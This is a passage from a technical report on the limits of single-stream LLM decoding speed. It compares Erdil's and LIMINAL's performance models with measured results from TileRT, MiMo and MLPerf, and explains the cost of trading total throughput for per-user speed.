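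| GPT-4 (reported design) | 16 | 460 | 106 |

Speculative decoding can halve the time per token for Llama 3 70B, so these speeds are not directly comparable with those of the simple model. In a separate comparison of GPU generations, Erdil gives 152 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B at 8 bits on 24 H100s, without stating whether this includes speculative decoding. The older A100 reaches 132 tokens per second on 32 GPUs, and the even older V100 reaches 105 tokens per second on 102 GPUs. The newer chips mainly reduce the number of GPUs needed. An H100 reads its memory almost four times as fast as a V100, but the maximum speed is only 45% higher.

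For ordinary decoding of the same model, the published equations give about 130 tokens per second on 8, 16 or 24 H100s, so adding a second and third server gains practically nothing. On 24 GPUs, most of the time per token goes to the 320 exchanges, which each take 17 microseconds plus 4 for the kernel. Reading from memory takes only 1.2 milliseconds.

The standard library's delays are therefore the most important numbers in the fuller model, but they are much too high for today's best software. Erdil acknowledged that providers might have faster code. NVIDIA's inference software replaced the ring with a one-step exchange for small messages. If each exchange took 2.4 microseconds, as in the best results on a single switch, and everything else stayed the same, the time per token on 24 GPUs would fall from 7.9 to 3.2 milliseconds, or about 310 tokens per second without speculative decoding.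 This would require 24 GPUs on one switch, which a GB200 rack has but an ordinary H100 server does not.

### Reading ahead and long texts

Both versions of the model add exchange time to reading time, although a chip can load weights during an exchange. Erdil leaves out this overlap for simplicity. Erdil estimates that the combined caches of 35 H100s could hold a whole layer of a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits. With more GPUs than that, most of the exchange time could overlap with reading.

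If reading and exchanges overlapped perfectly, the time per token would be the longer of the two times instead of their sum. In the simple model of Llama 3 70B, the two times are equal with about 20 GPUs, at roughly 2.2 milliseconds each. The maximum speed would then be about 450 tokens per second instead of 234. There would still be an optimal number of GPUs, because exchanges would still take longer as the group grew.

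*A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) found that three common programs, vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, did not do even the simpler kinds of overlapping by default, so the chips had to wait during tensor-parallel exchanges. Erdil's assumption therefore describes ordinary serving fairly well but is too pessimistic for specially written programs.

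The simple model also ignores the KV cache, so it overestimates speed for long texts. At 100,000 tokens, a model shaped like Llama 3 70B has a cache of about 33 gigabytes. If 26 GPUs divided it evenly, reading it would add 0.4 milliseconds per token, and the speed would fall from 234 to about 216 tokens per second. If they divided it only eight ways, one for each of the model's sets of keys and values, reading it would add 1.2 milliseconds per token, and the speed would fall to about 180.

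Splitting the cache by position as well would avoid most of this loss but would add another exchange between chips in each layer. Even the fuller model leaves out the extra communication needed to divide attention. Erdil judged that an accurate treatment would be too complicated, because the best way to divide the cache depends on its size.

### When the exchange time stays constant

With N chips, the reading time saved by adding one more shrinks as 1/N². If exchange time grows in proportion to N, √N or even log N, the exchange time added by another chip eventually exceeds the reading time it saves, and the answer slows down. This happens at a much smaller N with a ring than with a tree.

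A switch can remove this growth, since NVIDIA's two-shot method takes two steps for any number of GPUs. If every exchange takes a fixed time a, the time per token becomes

$$t(N)=Lna+\frac{R}{N}$$

Under this formula, every extra chip makes the answer slightly faster, and the time approaches a floor of Lna, the total time of all the exchanges.

The difference is large even for moderate numbers of chips. The following speeds are for Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, with the H100's memory bandwidth and the simple split, which needs 160 exchanges per token. The middle column uses NCCL's estimates for servers of eight GPUs, and the last uses 2.4 microseconds per exchange:

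| GPUs | Separate servers, standard library | One switch, tuned software |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 129 tokens/s | 176 tokens/s |
| 16 | 150 tokens/s | 329 tokens/s |
| 32 | 144 tokens/s | 585 tokens/s |
| 64 | 127 tokens/s | 955 tokens/s |
| 256 | 94 tokens/s | 1,819 tokens/s |
| No limit | falls towards 0 | rises towards 2,600 |

These speeds count only reading and exchanges, so real ones would be lower in both columns.

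Measurements support the pattern in the middle column. In tests by Singhania and colleagues on Perlmutter, Llama 3.1 70B stopped getting faster beyond 16 GPUs. The same calculation for Perlmutter's A100s, with four GPUs per server, gives 12.0 milliseconds per token on 8 GPUs, 9.2 on 16 and 8.7 on 32, so it also shows little improvement beyond 16. The University of Maryland's *Beyond NCCL*, which describes the same project, reports that computation kept getting faster as GPUs were added, but communication took more than half the time on 32 GPUs. So with standard software between servers, there is a number of chips beyond which the answer stops getting faster.

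For GPUs connected by a single switch, the only measurements are of the exchanges themselves. Shen and colleagues found that exchange times grew from about 1.5 microseconds with 2 GPUs to 2.4 with 64, or by roughly 0.2 microseconds per doubling. If that trend continued, Llama 3 70B would slow down after all, but only beyond about 1,000 GPUs, far more than the 72 in a GB200 rack.

Those measurements used 128-byte messages, but GPUs running Llama 3 70B exchange 16-kilobyte lists. In a one-shot exchange among 64 GPUs, each GPU receives about a megabyte. This takes a little over 1 microsecond over a GB200's links at 900 gigabytes per second, and that time grows in proportion to the number of GPUs. The two-shot method keeps the traffic to about 32 kilobytes per GPU but needs a second step. An exchange among 64 GPUs might therefore take 3 to 4 microseconds for this model. At 4 microseconds, 64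 GPUs would reach about 770 tokens per second instead of 955, which is still about four times as fast as eight GPUs.

In practice, an operator usually runs out of GPUs on the same fast network before reaching the number at which adding more would slow the answer. A 73rd GPU would have to be in another rack, and every exchange that included it would use the slower network. For the fastest single answer, an operator would therefore usually use all the GPUs connected to one switch and no others.

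The true floor is also higher than Lna, because each chip has fixed costs. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post, puts the minimum time for any matrix multiplication on an A100 at about 4.5 microseconds. Part of this time goes to starting the program and part to waiting for the chip's caches, where a single access can take hundreds of clock cycles. Llama 3 70B has at least 320 multiplications in sequence, which would take 1.4 milliseconds on any number of chips. Even with the megakernel that Taneja and colleagues used, overhead inside the chips took about 0.8 milliseconds for the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on eight GPUs. At the same rate per layer, 80 layers would take 2 milliseconds. Together with 0.4 milliseconds of exchanges, this would limit Llama 3 70B to about 420 tokens per second, even if reading the weights took no time.

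Near such a floor, the square-root rule no longer applies, because the fixed delays depend on the number of layers and hardly on their width. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so with enough chips on one switch it would take only about 1.6 times as long per token as the 70-billion-weight model, rather than the 2.4 times given by the square-root rule.

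## How fast could hardware with better memory and faster synchronisation go?

Erdil calculated speeds for chips and software that existed in 2024. Davies and colleagues at NVIDIA Research modelled memory that companies are only now building and exchanges faster than anyone has measured. They published their performance model, LIMINAL, in July 2025 and have since revised it. In LIMINAL, Llama 3.1 405B reaches at most 743 tokens per second on 128 chips with a very long text. In Erdil's fuller model, it reaches 122 on H100s, even with speculative decoding.

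### The formula and an example

For a dense model, the time for one pass is

$$t=\max\left(\frac{F}{NC},\ \frac{M}{NB}\right)+3La$$

F is the number of arithmetic operations, and M is the number of bytes of weights and KV cache to read. Each of the N chips does C operations per second and reads B bytes per second. The last term covers the three exchanges in each of the L layers, where a is the synchronisation latency of one exchange. Davies and colleagues set a to 0.2 microseconds for a group of eight chips and 1.5 microseconds for groups of 32 or 128. For mixture-of-experts models they add 0.8 microseconds per expert layer for routing, plus the time spent waiting for the busiest expert.

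Take Llama 3.1 405B with a text of 128K tokens, which is 131,072. At one byte per number, the weights take up 405 gigabytes and the cache 34. The standard chip in the study reads 4 terabytes per second. (The results fit if these are binary terabytes, so about 4.4 trillion bytes.) Reading 439 gigabytes with 128 such chips takes 0.78 milliseconds. The arithmetic is faster than that, so it adds nothing. The exchanges take

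$$126\times3\times1.5\ \text{µs}=0.57\ \text{ms}$$

and the total is 1.35 milliseconds, or 743 tokens per second. With instant exchanges the speed would be almost 1,300. With unlimited bandwidth and the same exchanges, it would be about 1,760. So even a perfect memory would make this model only 2.4 times as fast.

Dividing the cache by position requires a third exchange per layer, but for a long text it saves time overall. Without this split, every chip would read one of the model's eight sets of keys and values, which takes about 0.96 milliseconds. Dividing the cache evenly among 128 chips cuts that to 0.06 milliseconds, while the extra exchanges add 0.19. With 4,096 tokens, however, the split saves about 0.03 milliseconds and the extra exchanges still add 0.19, so two exchanges per layer would be faster.

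These are the study's top speeds for one request, in tokens per second:

| Model | Length of text | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 4K | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128K | 378 | 990 | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4K | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128K | 80 | 271 | 743 |

The smaller model gains less from the last step, from 32 chips to 128, because each chip already has little to read from memory. On 128 chips, exchanges between chips take up about three quarters of the model's time per token.

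### Five kinds of chip

The standard chip uses HBM3, the memory of the H100's generation. Davies and colleagues compare it with four others:

- a chip with HBM4, the next generation, which NVIDIA's Rubin GPU uses
- a chip with 3D-DRAM, in which layers of memory sit directly above or below the processor, giving about eight times the bandwidth of HBM3
- a chip that keeps everything in on-chip SRAM, with about 30 times the bandwidth
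- a wafer-scale chip, made from a whole disc of silicon instead of a small piece of one, with connections designed for fast all-reduces

They varied the latency of an exchange from 0.2 to 10 microseconds and compared groups of 128 chips with groups of eight, whose exchanges always took 0.2. For Llama 3.1 405B with a 128K-token text, the formula gives these speeds:

| Memory | 8 chips, 0.2 µs | 128 chips, 10 µs | 128 chips, 1.5 µs | 128 chips, 0.2 µs |
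|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 80 | 220 | 740 | 1,170 |
| 3D-DRAM | 610 | 260 | 1,500 | 5,800 |
| SRAM | 2,030 | 260 | 1,690 | 9,800 |

With HBM3, 128 chips with slow exchanges easily beat eight with fast ones. Reading from memory takes so long on eight chips that the larger group would still be faster even if each exchange took 30 microseconds. Davies and colleagues say this challenges the conventional wisdom that tensor parallelism should stay within a small group.

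Faster memory reverses the result. With 3D-DRAM, the larger group is faster only if each exchange takes less than about 4 microseconds, and with SRAM the threshold is about 1.2. (Eight SRAM chips couldn't hold this model, so the last row shows only the effect of bandwidth alone.) Multiplying the bandwidth by 30 raises the speed of 128 chips by a fifth if each exchange takes 10 microseconds, and more than eightfold if it takes 0.2. This is why Davies and colleagues conclude that latency becomes decisive once bandwidth is about ten times that of HBM3. They found substantial gains from reducing latency below 2.5 microseconds.

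Smaller improvements in memory are still worthwhile. Quadrupling the memory bandwidth of the 128 HBM3 chips would make the 405-billion-weight model about 1.8 times as fast if each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds, and 3.2 times as fast if it takes 0.2 microseconds.

3D-DRAM is perhaps the least proven of the faster memories. One real example is the Raptor accelerator from the start-up d-Matrix, which, according to HotHardware, has up to four layers of DRAM underneath the processor. ServeTheHome reports d-Matrix's figure for the energy needed to fetch a bit this way as 0.3 to 0.4 picojoules, about a tenth of what HBM4 needs. Heat is the difficulty, because DRAM loses data when it gets too hot. d-Matrix says that liquid cooling can keep a single layer below 100 °C if the processor on top of it gives off no more than half a watt per square millimetre. Davies and colleagues assume twice that power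 density for their chips. A chip built for decoding could probably manage with less power, since a single request uses at most 1% of the arithmetic capacity in their model.

They also modelled CENT, a published design that does the arithmetic inside the memory devices. With tensor parallelism, it reached 289 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B with a 4K-token context but only 38 at 128K, because it runs attention on a single device and so can use only that device's bandwidth to read the cache. As a pipeline, it produced 371 tokens per second in total and 12 for each user.

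### Speed against tokens per watt

The fastest setting in the study is extremely inefficient. It runs Llama 3 70B on 128 chips to produce 2,059 tokens per second for one user, or about 16 per chip. Davies and colleagues found that reducing the user's speed slightly, to 1,913 tokens per second, gives nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

In the formula, the two speeds correspond to batches of one request and of 32. All the requests in a batch share the 0.36 milliseconds of exchanges and the 0.13 milliseconds spent reading the weights and the first request's cache. Each further request adds only the time to read its own cache, which is 1.2 microseconds at 4K tokens. The study counts a fixed amount of power for each chip however busy it is, so 30 times the output means 30 times the tokens per watt.

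This estimate is too favourable to batching because the formula uses the same latency for an exchange whether it carries the results of one request or 32, whereas larger messages took noticeably longer in the flash-comm tests. Users would therefore lose more than 7% of their speed, but batching would still be well worth it.

Serving requests together slows each user much more when the texts are long. At 128K tokens, each request has a 21-gigabyte cache. Serving 32 of them together would cut each user's speed from about 1,900 tokens per second to 590, while raising total output about tenfold. Real systems that already run large batches also lose more output for a given gain in speed. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output of each GPU from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

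For Llama 3 70B with short texts, the wafer-scale design raised the top speed 1.6-fold and produced at least ten times as many tokens per watt at that speed. At lower speeds, where other chips can serve large batches, the wafer-scale design and the SRAM chip were nearly ten times less efficient because they have little room for caches. HBM4 and 3D-DRAM roughly doubled the speed of the 405-billion-weight model and also improved its efficiency. Davies and colleagues therefore favour DRAM, which can serve one user quickly or many users efficiently. Their comparison leaves out the energy for sending data between chips or across a wafer, so it overstates the efficiency of designs that communicate a lot.

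### 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 tokens per second

Davies and colleagues conclude that current and near-future hardware can sustain 1,000 to 2,500 tokens per second on leading models, and that reaching 10,000 also requires changes to the algorithms. They are slightly more optimistic about hardware in the abstract of the revised version, where they call for new algorithms only to exceed 10,000.

Even 10,000 tokens per second is hard to reach because each token requires so many exchanges. Llama 3.1 405B would have to fit 378 exchanges into 0.1 milliseconds, which allows 0.26 microseconds for each, even if reading from memory took no time. Shen and colleagues estimated a minimum of 1.4 microseconds per exchange on a GB200. The 70-billion-weight model would have 0.42 microseconds per exchange, which is still far too little. To reach 10,000 tokens per second, a designer has to remove exchanges or produce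 several tokens per pass.

A later set of slides is more optimistic. Sankaralingam, in *Serving Intelligence*, says that established technology can "easily" reach 5,000 tokens per second and that new algorithms become necessary on the way to 50,000 or 100,000. Sankaralingam is a co-author of the LIMINAL study, and the slides use the same model with HBM3 chips. Most of the difference comes from the language models on the list:

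| Model | Layers | Weights | 8 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 405 billion | 80 | 780 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94 | 235 billion | 863 | 1,900 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 70 billion | 381 | 2,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 671 billion | 522 | 2,400 |
| Kimi K2 | 61 | 1 trillion | – | 2,600 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 117 billion | 3,200 | 5,000 |

The two Llama models are no faster on 128 chips than in the paper. DeepSeek-V3 rises from 661 in the paper to 2,400 in the slides, apparently because the slides count only the weights a token uses, whereas the paper's estimate has the chips reading all of them. The figure of 5,000 is for gpt-oss-120b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that uses about 5 billion weights per token.

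On 128 chips, the models' ranking by speed in the table follows their number of layers much more closely than their number of weights. Kimi K2 is faster than Qwen3-235B despite having over four times as many weights, because it has a third fewer layers. In gpt-oss-120b, 108 exchanges at 1.5 microseconds each, plus the routing delays, take 0.19 of the 0.20 milliseconds per token, so better memory would barely speed it up. To get from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens per second, its exchanges would have to take less than 0.19 microseconds each.

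Sankaralingam also gives a more cautious estimate in the slides, that giving up 5 to 10% of the speed would bring more than five times the efficiency.

### Why the ceilings are higher than Erdil's

Erdil's simple model gives Llama 3 70B at most 234 tokens per second, and LIMINAL gives it 2,059. Neither model lets chips read weights during an exchange, so that isn't the reason. Changing Erdil's assumptions into those of Davies and colleagues one at a time shows how much each contributes. Every row keeps the changes above it:

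| Assumption | Best number of chips | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's simple model | 26 | 234 |
| One byte per weight instead of two | 16 | 308 |
| 4.4 terabytes per second instead of 3.3 | 14 | 346 |
| Three exchanges per layer instead of four | 16 | 411 |
| 1.5 µs per exchange for any group up to 128 | 128 | about 2,060 |

The last change accounts for a factor of five, and all the others together account for less than a factor of two. In Erdil's model, an exchange on 128 chips would take about 21 microseconds. Davies and colleagues assume a switch that keeps it at 1.5 microseconds, so even their figure for 128 chips isn't a maximum.

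Erdil's fuller model is further from LIMINAL, although both assume one byte per weight. It uses the standard library's delays and adds time for kernel launches. With 320 exchanges per token, the launches alone take 1.3 milliseconds, more than twice as long as the entire pass in LIMINAL.

### The assumed latencies and the measured ones

The 0.2 microseconds that LIMINAL assumes for an exchange between eight chips is far below anything measured on GPUs. The best small all-reduces on eight H200s take about 2.4 microseconds, and the theoretical minimum on a GB200 is seven times the assumed value. When NVIDIA ran Gemma 2 on eight H100s, all-reduces of about 30 kilobytes took up roughly 23% of the decoding time. In LIMINAL, exchanges take up 2% of the time for Llama 3 70B on eight chips. The error has little effect on the predicted speed, because reading from memory takes much longer than the exchanges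 on eight chips. At 2.4 microseconds per exchange, Llama 3.1 405B would run at 75 tokens per second instead of 80.

On 128 chips the assumption matters much more, though it is closer to the truth, since tuned software needs roughly 2.4 to 4 microseconds for 64 GPUs. Ordinary software is much slower. *Where tensor-parallel inference hits the NVLink wall* (2026), a blog post, reports a floor of about 23 microseconds for small all-reduces with NCCL on four H100s, which CUDA graphs lowered. Putting these times into the formula for 128 chips gives:

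| Time per exchange | Llama 3 70B, 4K tokens | Llama 3.1 405B, 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 µs (assumed in LIMINAL) | 2,060 | 743 |
| 2.4 µs (tuned software, tiny messages) | 1,420 | 590 |
| 4 µs (rough estimate for longer lists) | 920 | 440 |
| 23 µs (standard library) | 180 | 110 |

The distance between the first row and the last is mostly a matter of software and network design. Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, counts faster collective communication among two major opportunities that the whole chip industry missed between 2017 and 2024, although engineers could have recognised it years earlier. (The other was building separate chips for prefill and decode.)

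LIMINAL also leaves out most of the overhead inside each chip. The revised abstract reports a mean absolute error of 7.6% against language models running on existing hardware, but other checks by Davies and colleagues came out much worse. For one large matrix multiplication from Llama 3.1 405B, the model predicted 146 microseconds and an H100 took 736. They blame much of the gap on software, including kernel launches and weights that the chip did not load early enough. They also compared LIMINAL with a detailed simulation of an unnamed commercial chip, using batches of 16 or 32 requests and texts of 100,000 tokens:

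| Model | LIMINAL | Detailed simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1,053 tokens/s | 463 tokens/s |
| Llama 405B | 495 tokens/s | 283 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 537 tokens/s | 342 tokens/s |

The detailed simulation reached 44 to 64% of the predicted speeds, with the largest shortfall for the smallest model.

Newer chips read memory faster than the study's standard chip. A Vera Rubin rack has only 72 GPUs, but together they read memory about two and a half times as fast as the 128 HBM3 chips. By the formula, such a rack would run Llama 3.1 405B with a 128K-token text at 1,130 tokens per second if each exchange took 1.5 microseconds, and at 820 if it took 2.4. If real chips fell as far short of the formula as the simulated chip did for this model, the second figure would drop to about 470.

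## How fast do GPU systems run one stream today, and what does the speed cost?

In 2026, the fastest GPU systems generate about 500 to 1,000 tokens per second for a single answer, using only eight GPUs. Ordinary services typically generate 35 to 55 tokens per second. Most of this gap comes from cost, because GPUs that serve one request at a time produce very few tokens in total.

### The fastest measured streams

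SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open benchmark that tests many chips and serving programs and compares the speed each user gets with the total output. In August 2026 it added TileRT, a serving program that handles one request at a time. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports that TileRT ran GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at up to 500 tokens per second on eight B200s, about three times as fast as a GB300 NVL72 rack with conventional software. Two months earlier, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) had reported more than 1,000 tokens per second with TileRT for a model with a trillion weights.

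Both are mixture-of-experts models that use about 42 billion weights per token. These are the main results, with a dash for unspecified details:

| Model and software | GPUs | Bits per weight | Prompt + answer | Requests at once | Speculative decoding | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, TileRT | 8 | 4 for experts | – | – | yes | over 1,000 |
| GLM-5, TileRT | 8 B200 | 8 | 1K + 1K | 1 | – | 494 |
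| GLM-5, TileRT | 8 B200 | 8 | 8K + 1K | 1 | – | 340 |
| GLM-5, conventional | – | 4 | 1K + 1K | – | – | 256 |
| GLM-5, conventional | GB300 NVL72 | 4 | 8K + 1K | – | yes | 181 |
| GLM-5, conventional | B300 | 8 | 8K + 1K | – | yes | 114 |

At the same precision and with short texts, TileRT was 3.6 times as fast as the best conventional result of 136 tokens per second. The B300 and GB300 are newer than the B200, so the chips don't explain TileRT's lead.

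For comparison, the fastest setup that Taneja and colleagues tested ran Llama 3.1 8B at about 830 tokens per second on eight H200s, without guessing. That model uses only a fifth as many weights per token.

### How TileRT works

TileRT is a megakernel that keeps running for the whole answer, so the server launches it only once. On each GPU, some groups of threads fetch weights while others do arithmetic or exchange results with other GPUs. Intermediate results mostly stay on the chip instead of going out to HBM and back.

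Whole GPUs can also do different jobs. GLM-5.1, a later version of the model, attends only to selected earlier tokens. SemiAnalysis explains that one GPU selects those tokens while the other seven compute attention. Splitting the selection evenly across the GPUs would have added exchanges between them, because the selection depends on information about the whole text.

Even with this software, reading the weights takes less than half the time. At one byte per weight, GLM-5 has to read about 42 gigabytes per token. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second, so the reading takes 0.66 milliseconds, while each token takes 2.02 milliseconds at 494 tokens per second. If TileRT produced one token per pass, dividing the same reading among 72 GPUs with no added delay would raise the speed only to about 690 tokens per second, so shortening the fixed delays would now help more than adding chips.

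TileRT may have produced several tokens per pass. The software supports speculative decoding, and SemiAnalysis doesn't say whether this test used it. If the test did, each pass took longer than 2.02 milliseconds.

The main drawback is that engineers must plan the megakernel separately for each model. They decide in advance how to divide the matrices, which data to keep on the chip and when to exchange results. A new attention mechanism can make much of that plan useless. In August, the public version supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and InferenceX had already retired GLM-5.1 from its main tests.

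### Eight guesses per pass

Much of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's speed comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes eight tokens at a time. When MiMo-V2.5-Pro writes code, 6.3 of the eight are right on average, so generating 1,000 tokens per second takes about 160 passes through the large model per second, or one every 6.3 milliseconds.

Other text is harder to guess than code. Xiaomi reports an average of 5.56 accepted tokens per pass for mathematics and reasoning and 4.29 for agent tasks. At the same number of passes per second, these tasks would run at about 880 and 680 tokens per second. Acceptance is even lower in general conversation, so the advertised speed mainly applies to code.

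A pass that checks eight tokens also reads more weights than one that produces a single token. vLLM's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* gives the model's size as 1.02 trillion weights and says 8 of its 384 experts are active for each token. This implies about 1 trillion weights in the experts and 21 billion elsewhere. Eight tokens that chose their experts independently would together need about 15.5% of the experts, by Erdil's formula for batches.

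At half a byte per expert weight and one byte for the rest, that comes to about 99 gigabytes, compared with 32 for one token. The GPUs read about three times as much data and get up to six times as many tokens. Neighbouring tokens often choose some of the same experts, which reduces the amount of data read.

Xiaomi doesn't name the GPUs. Eight B200s would read 99 gigabytes in about 1.5 milliseconds, a quarter of the time for one pass. The model has 70 layers, and two all-reduces per layer at 2.4 microseconds each would add only 0.3 milliseconds. Most of the remaining time probably goes to drafting the guesses, arithmetic and overhead inside each chip.

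### Why the results beat the 2025 predictions

Erdil's fuller model predicts a top speed of 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 on 14 H100s, including speculative decoding. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, slightly fewer than the two models above. TileRT ran GLM-5 at more than twice that predicted speed, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro ran at almost five times that speed.

Newer chips explain little of the gap, because the new systems also use fewer of them. Eight B200s together read 64 terabytes per second, compared with 47 for 14 H100s. Software explains more of the gap. Erdil assumed that chips exchange data through the standard library, which is slow, and that each exchange needs a separate kernel launch. Tuned code and megakernels largely avoid both delays. Conventional software stayed below 215 tokens per second at 8 bits even on newer chips, so Erdil's ceiling was, if anything, too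 high for such software.

Drafting has also become much faster. Erdil assumed that Llama 3 8B drafts tokens one at a time. In the simple model, it can generate at most 966 tokens per second, so drafting eight takes more than 8 milliseconds. Xiaomi's draft model fills in all eight positions in a single pass, and the whole cycle of drafting and checking takes 6.3 milliseconds.

These models are much faster than large dense ones because they are sparse, but DeepSeek-V3 is just as sparse, so sparsity doesn't explain the gap with Erdil's figure for it. Storing the experts in four bits does help MiMo-V2.5-Pro run faster.

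The LIMINAL model of Davies and colleagues is closer to the measurements for small groups of chips. In his slides, Sankaralingam uses it to estimate that DeepSeek-V3 would run at 522 tokens per second on eight HBM3 chips without speculative decoding. TileRT reached nearly the same speed with GLM-5, but on chips that read memory almost twice as fast. No GPU result here comes near the 2,400 tokens per second that the slides give for 128 chips.

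### The cost of serving few users

The fastest setting wastes most of the hardware, as the thirtyfold loss of output that SemiAnalysis measured for a tenfold gain in speed illustrates.

A newer benchmark, *MLPerf Endpoints* from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests this trade-off with realistic agent sessions. It charts total output and speed per user as the number of simultaneous requests grows. Version 1.0 came out in November 2026. The sessions involve coding and business tasks, and according to NVIDIA (2026), the median text length grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to 200,000 by the 300th.

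For the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results at 5 and 1,536 simultaneous requests. NVIDIA gives one in between:

| Requests at once | Total output, tokens/s | Output per request, tokens/s | Time to first token, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 s |
| 1,024 | 41,414 | 40 | 4.7 s |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 s |

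Serving 1,536 requests at once instead of 5 cuts each user's speed to a fifth but multiplies total output by 61. If both runs used the same number of GPUs, each token at the higher speed needs 61 times as much GPU time.

The rows may come from different setups. NVIDIA's result is for the model Kimi K3 on 32 GPUs, while Nexithon Technologies names neither the model nor the number of GPUs. NVIDIA's result was provisional, pending review by MLCommons. The speeds in the table are total output divided by the number of requests, so they include the wait for the first token. NVIDIA averages differently and gives 50.4 tokens per second per user for the middle row.

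Five users share the system in the top row, so its speed isn't Vera Rubin's maximum for a single stream. The row still shows how far a practical service with long texts can fall short of the records set with short prompts.

NVIDIA used the middle row to claim that Vera Rubin produces more than ten times the output per kilowatt of its previous system, the GB300 NVL72. The comparison required at least 50 tokens per second per user. The GB300 run used 48 GPUs for 48 requests and gave each user 56.2 tokens per second. It produced 2,210 tokens per second in total, or 46 per GPU, compared with 1,294 per GPU for Vera Rubin. With only one request per GPU, the GB300 was probably close to its top speed for this workload, where its efficiency was very poor. The gap might be much smaller at a lower speed.

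### Why most services run at 35 to 55 tokens per second

In February 2026, *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that a typical provider served DeepSeek-R1 at about 35 tokens per second. GPU memory size helps explain why providers choose speeds like this.

An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory, and a Rubin GPU takes 15. If operators fill the memory with weights and KV caches and the GPU reads all of it in every pass, the GPU completes 41 to 67 passes per second. As long as reading takes longer than arithmetic, operators have little reason to run more slowly, because the memory has no room for more requests. To run faster, the GPU has to read less per pass and therefore serve fewer requests.

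The cost of doing so follows from a short calculation. Let w be the share of memory that the weights occupy, and let s be the speed relative to a pass that reads everything. Such a pass can read only 1/s of the memory. The weights take up w of that, which leaves 1/s − w for caches. The number of requests shrinks in the same proportion, but each request gets tokens s times as fast. Total output is then proportional to

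$$s\left(\frac{1}{s}-w\right)=1-ws$$

and the cost per token, relative to the slowest setting, is

$$\frac{1-w}{1-ws}$$

If the weights occupy an eighth of the memory, the costs are:

| Speed | Cost per token |
|---|---|
| 1× | 1.0× |
| 2× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 1.8× |
| 6× | 3.5× |
| 7× | 7.0× |

At eight times the speed, the GPU would have time to read the weights but no caches. The cost therefore rises slowly at first, then steeply as speed approaches this limit. In practice, it rises sooner because fixed delays take up a larger share of a shorter pass.

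InferenceX results for agent sessions show the cheap part of the curve. For GLM-5.3 on a GB300 NVL72, SemiAnalysis lists 16,586 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 135. At 152 per user, SemiAnalysis lists 15,727, or $0.04 per million tokens. Each user gains 13% in speed while the system loses only 5% of its throughput. (The totals apparently include the prompts, most of which the system reuses from earlier turns, so $0.04 isn't the cost of a million newly written tokens.)

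The calculation doesn't suit models with very small caches, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. So many requests fit in memory that arithmetic becomes the limit before the memory is full. The operator can still shorten each pass by serving fewer requests, but the cost then also depends on the chip's arithmetic speed.

### The cost of adding chips

Operators can also speed up answers by spreading the model over more GPUs. Erdil's fuller model combines both methods to find the number of GPUs, the split and the batch size that reach each speed at the lowest cost. In the simple formula, if operators add GPUs but keep the batch size fixed, the GPU time per token is proportional to the number of GPUs multiplied by the time per pass.

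For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on H100s, that gives:

| GPUs | Tokens per second | GPU time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.0× |
| 8 | 154 | 1.2× |
| 12 | 196 | 1.4× |
| 16 | 219 | 1.7× |
| 26 | 234 | 2.6× |
| 32 | 232 | 3.3× |

(The first row is only a reference, because the model doesn't fit on one H100.)

Going from one GPU to eight produces the answer more than six times as fast and uses about 20% more GPU time per token. Going from 16 to 26 adds 7% to the speed and about 50% to the GPU time per token. An operator who wants the highest ratio of speed to GPU time per token would choose about 12 GPUs, which give 84% of the top speed for 55% of the GPU time per token that the top speed requires. Someone who values speed more would use more GPUs, up to 26.

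This table leaves out smaller batches, so it understates the cost of the highest speeds.

### What large groups of GPUs are good for

So far, the main advantage of a 72-GPU rack over eight GPUs has been lower cost at moderate speeds, rather than the much faster single answers that the theory might suggest. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a GB200 NVL72 produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the difference in output per GPU had nearly disappeared, and the rack cost more per token.

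At moderate speeds, a rack can serve a large batch and spread the experts over many GPUs, so each GPU holds fewer weights and has more room for caches. This makes w smaller in the calculation above. At high speeds, the batch is small enough to fit on eight GPUs with fast links, and the other 64 add little. Conventional software also has too much overhead per pass to benefit much from reading the weights faster.

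*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic. According to a summary by Nexithon Technologies, the index rates one GB300 at about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agent workloads, although the GB300 does only 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second. It also rates a GPU in a 72-GPU rack at about 1.9 times the capacity of the same kind of GPU in a group of eight.

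These figures describe how much a chip can serve, so a single answer doesn't necessarily arrive 25 times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

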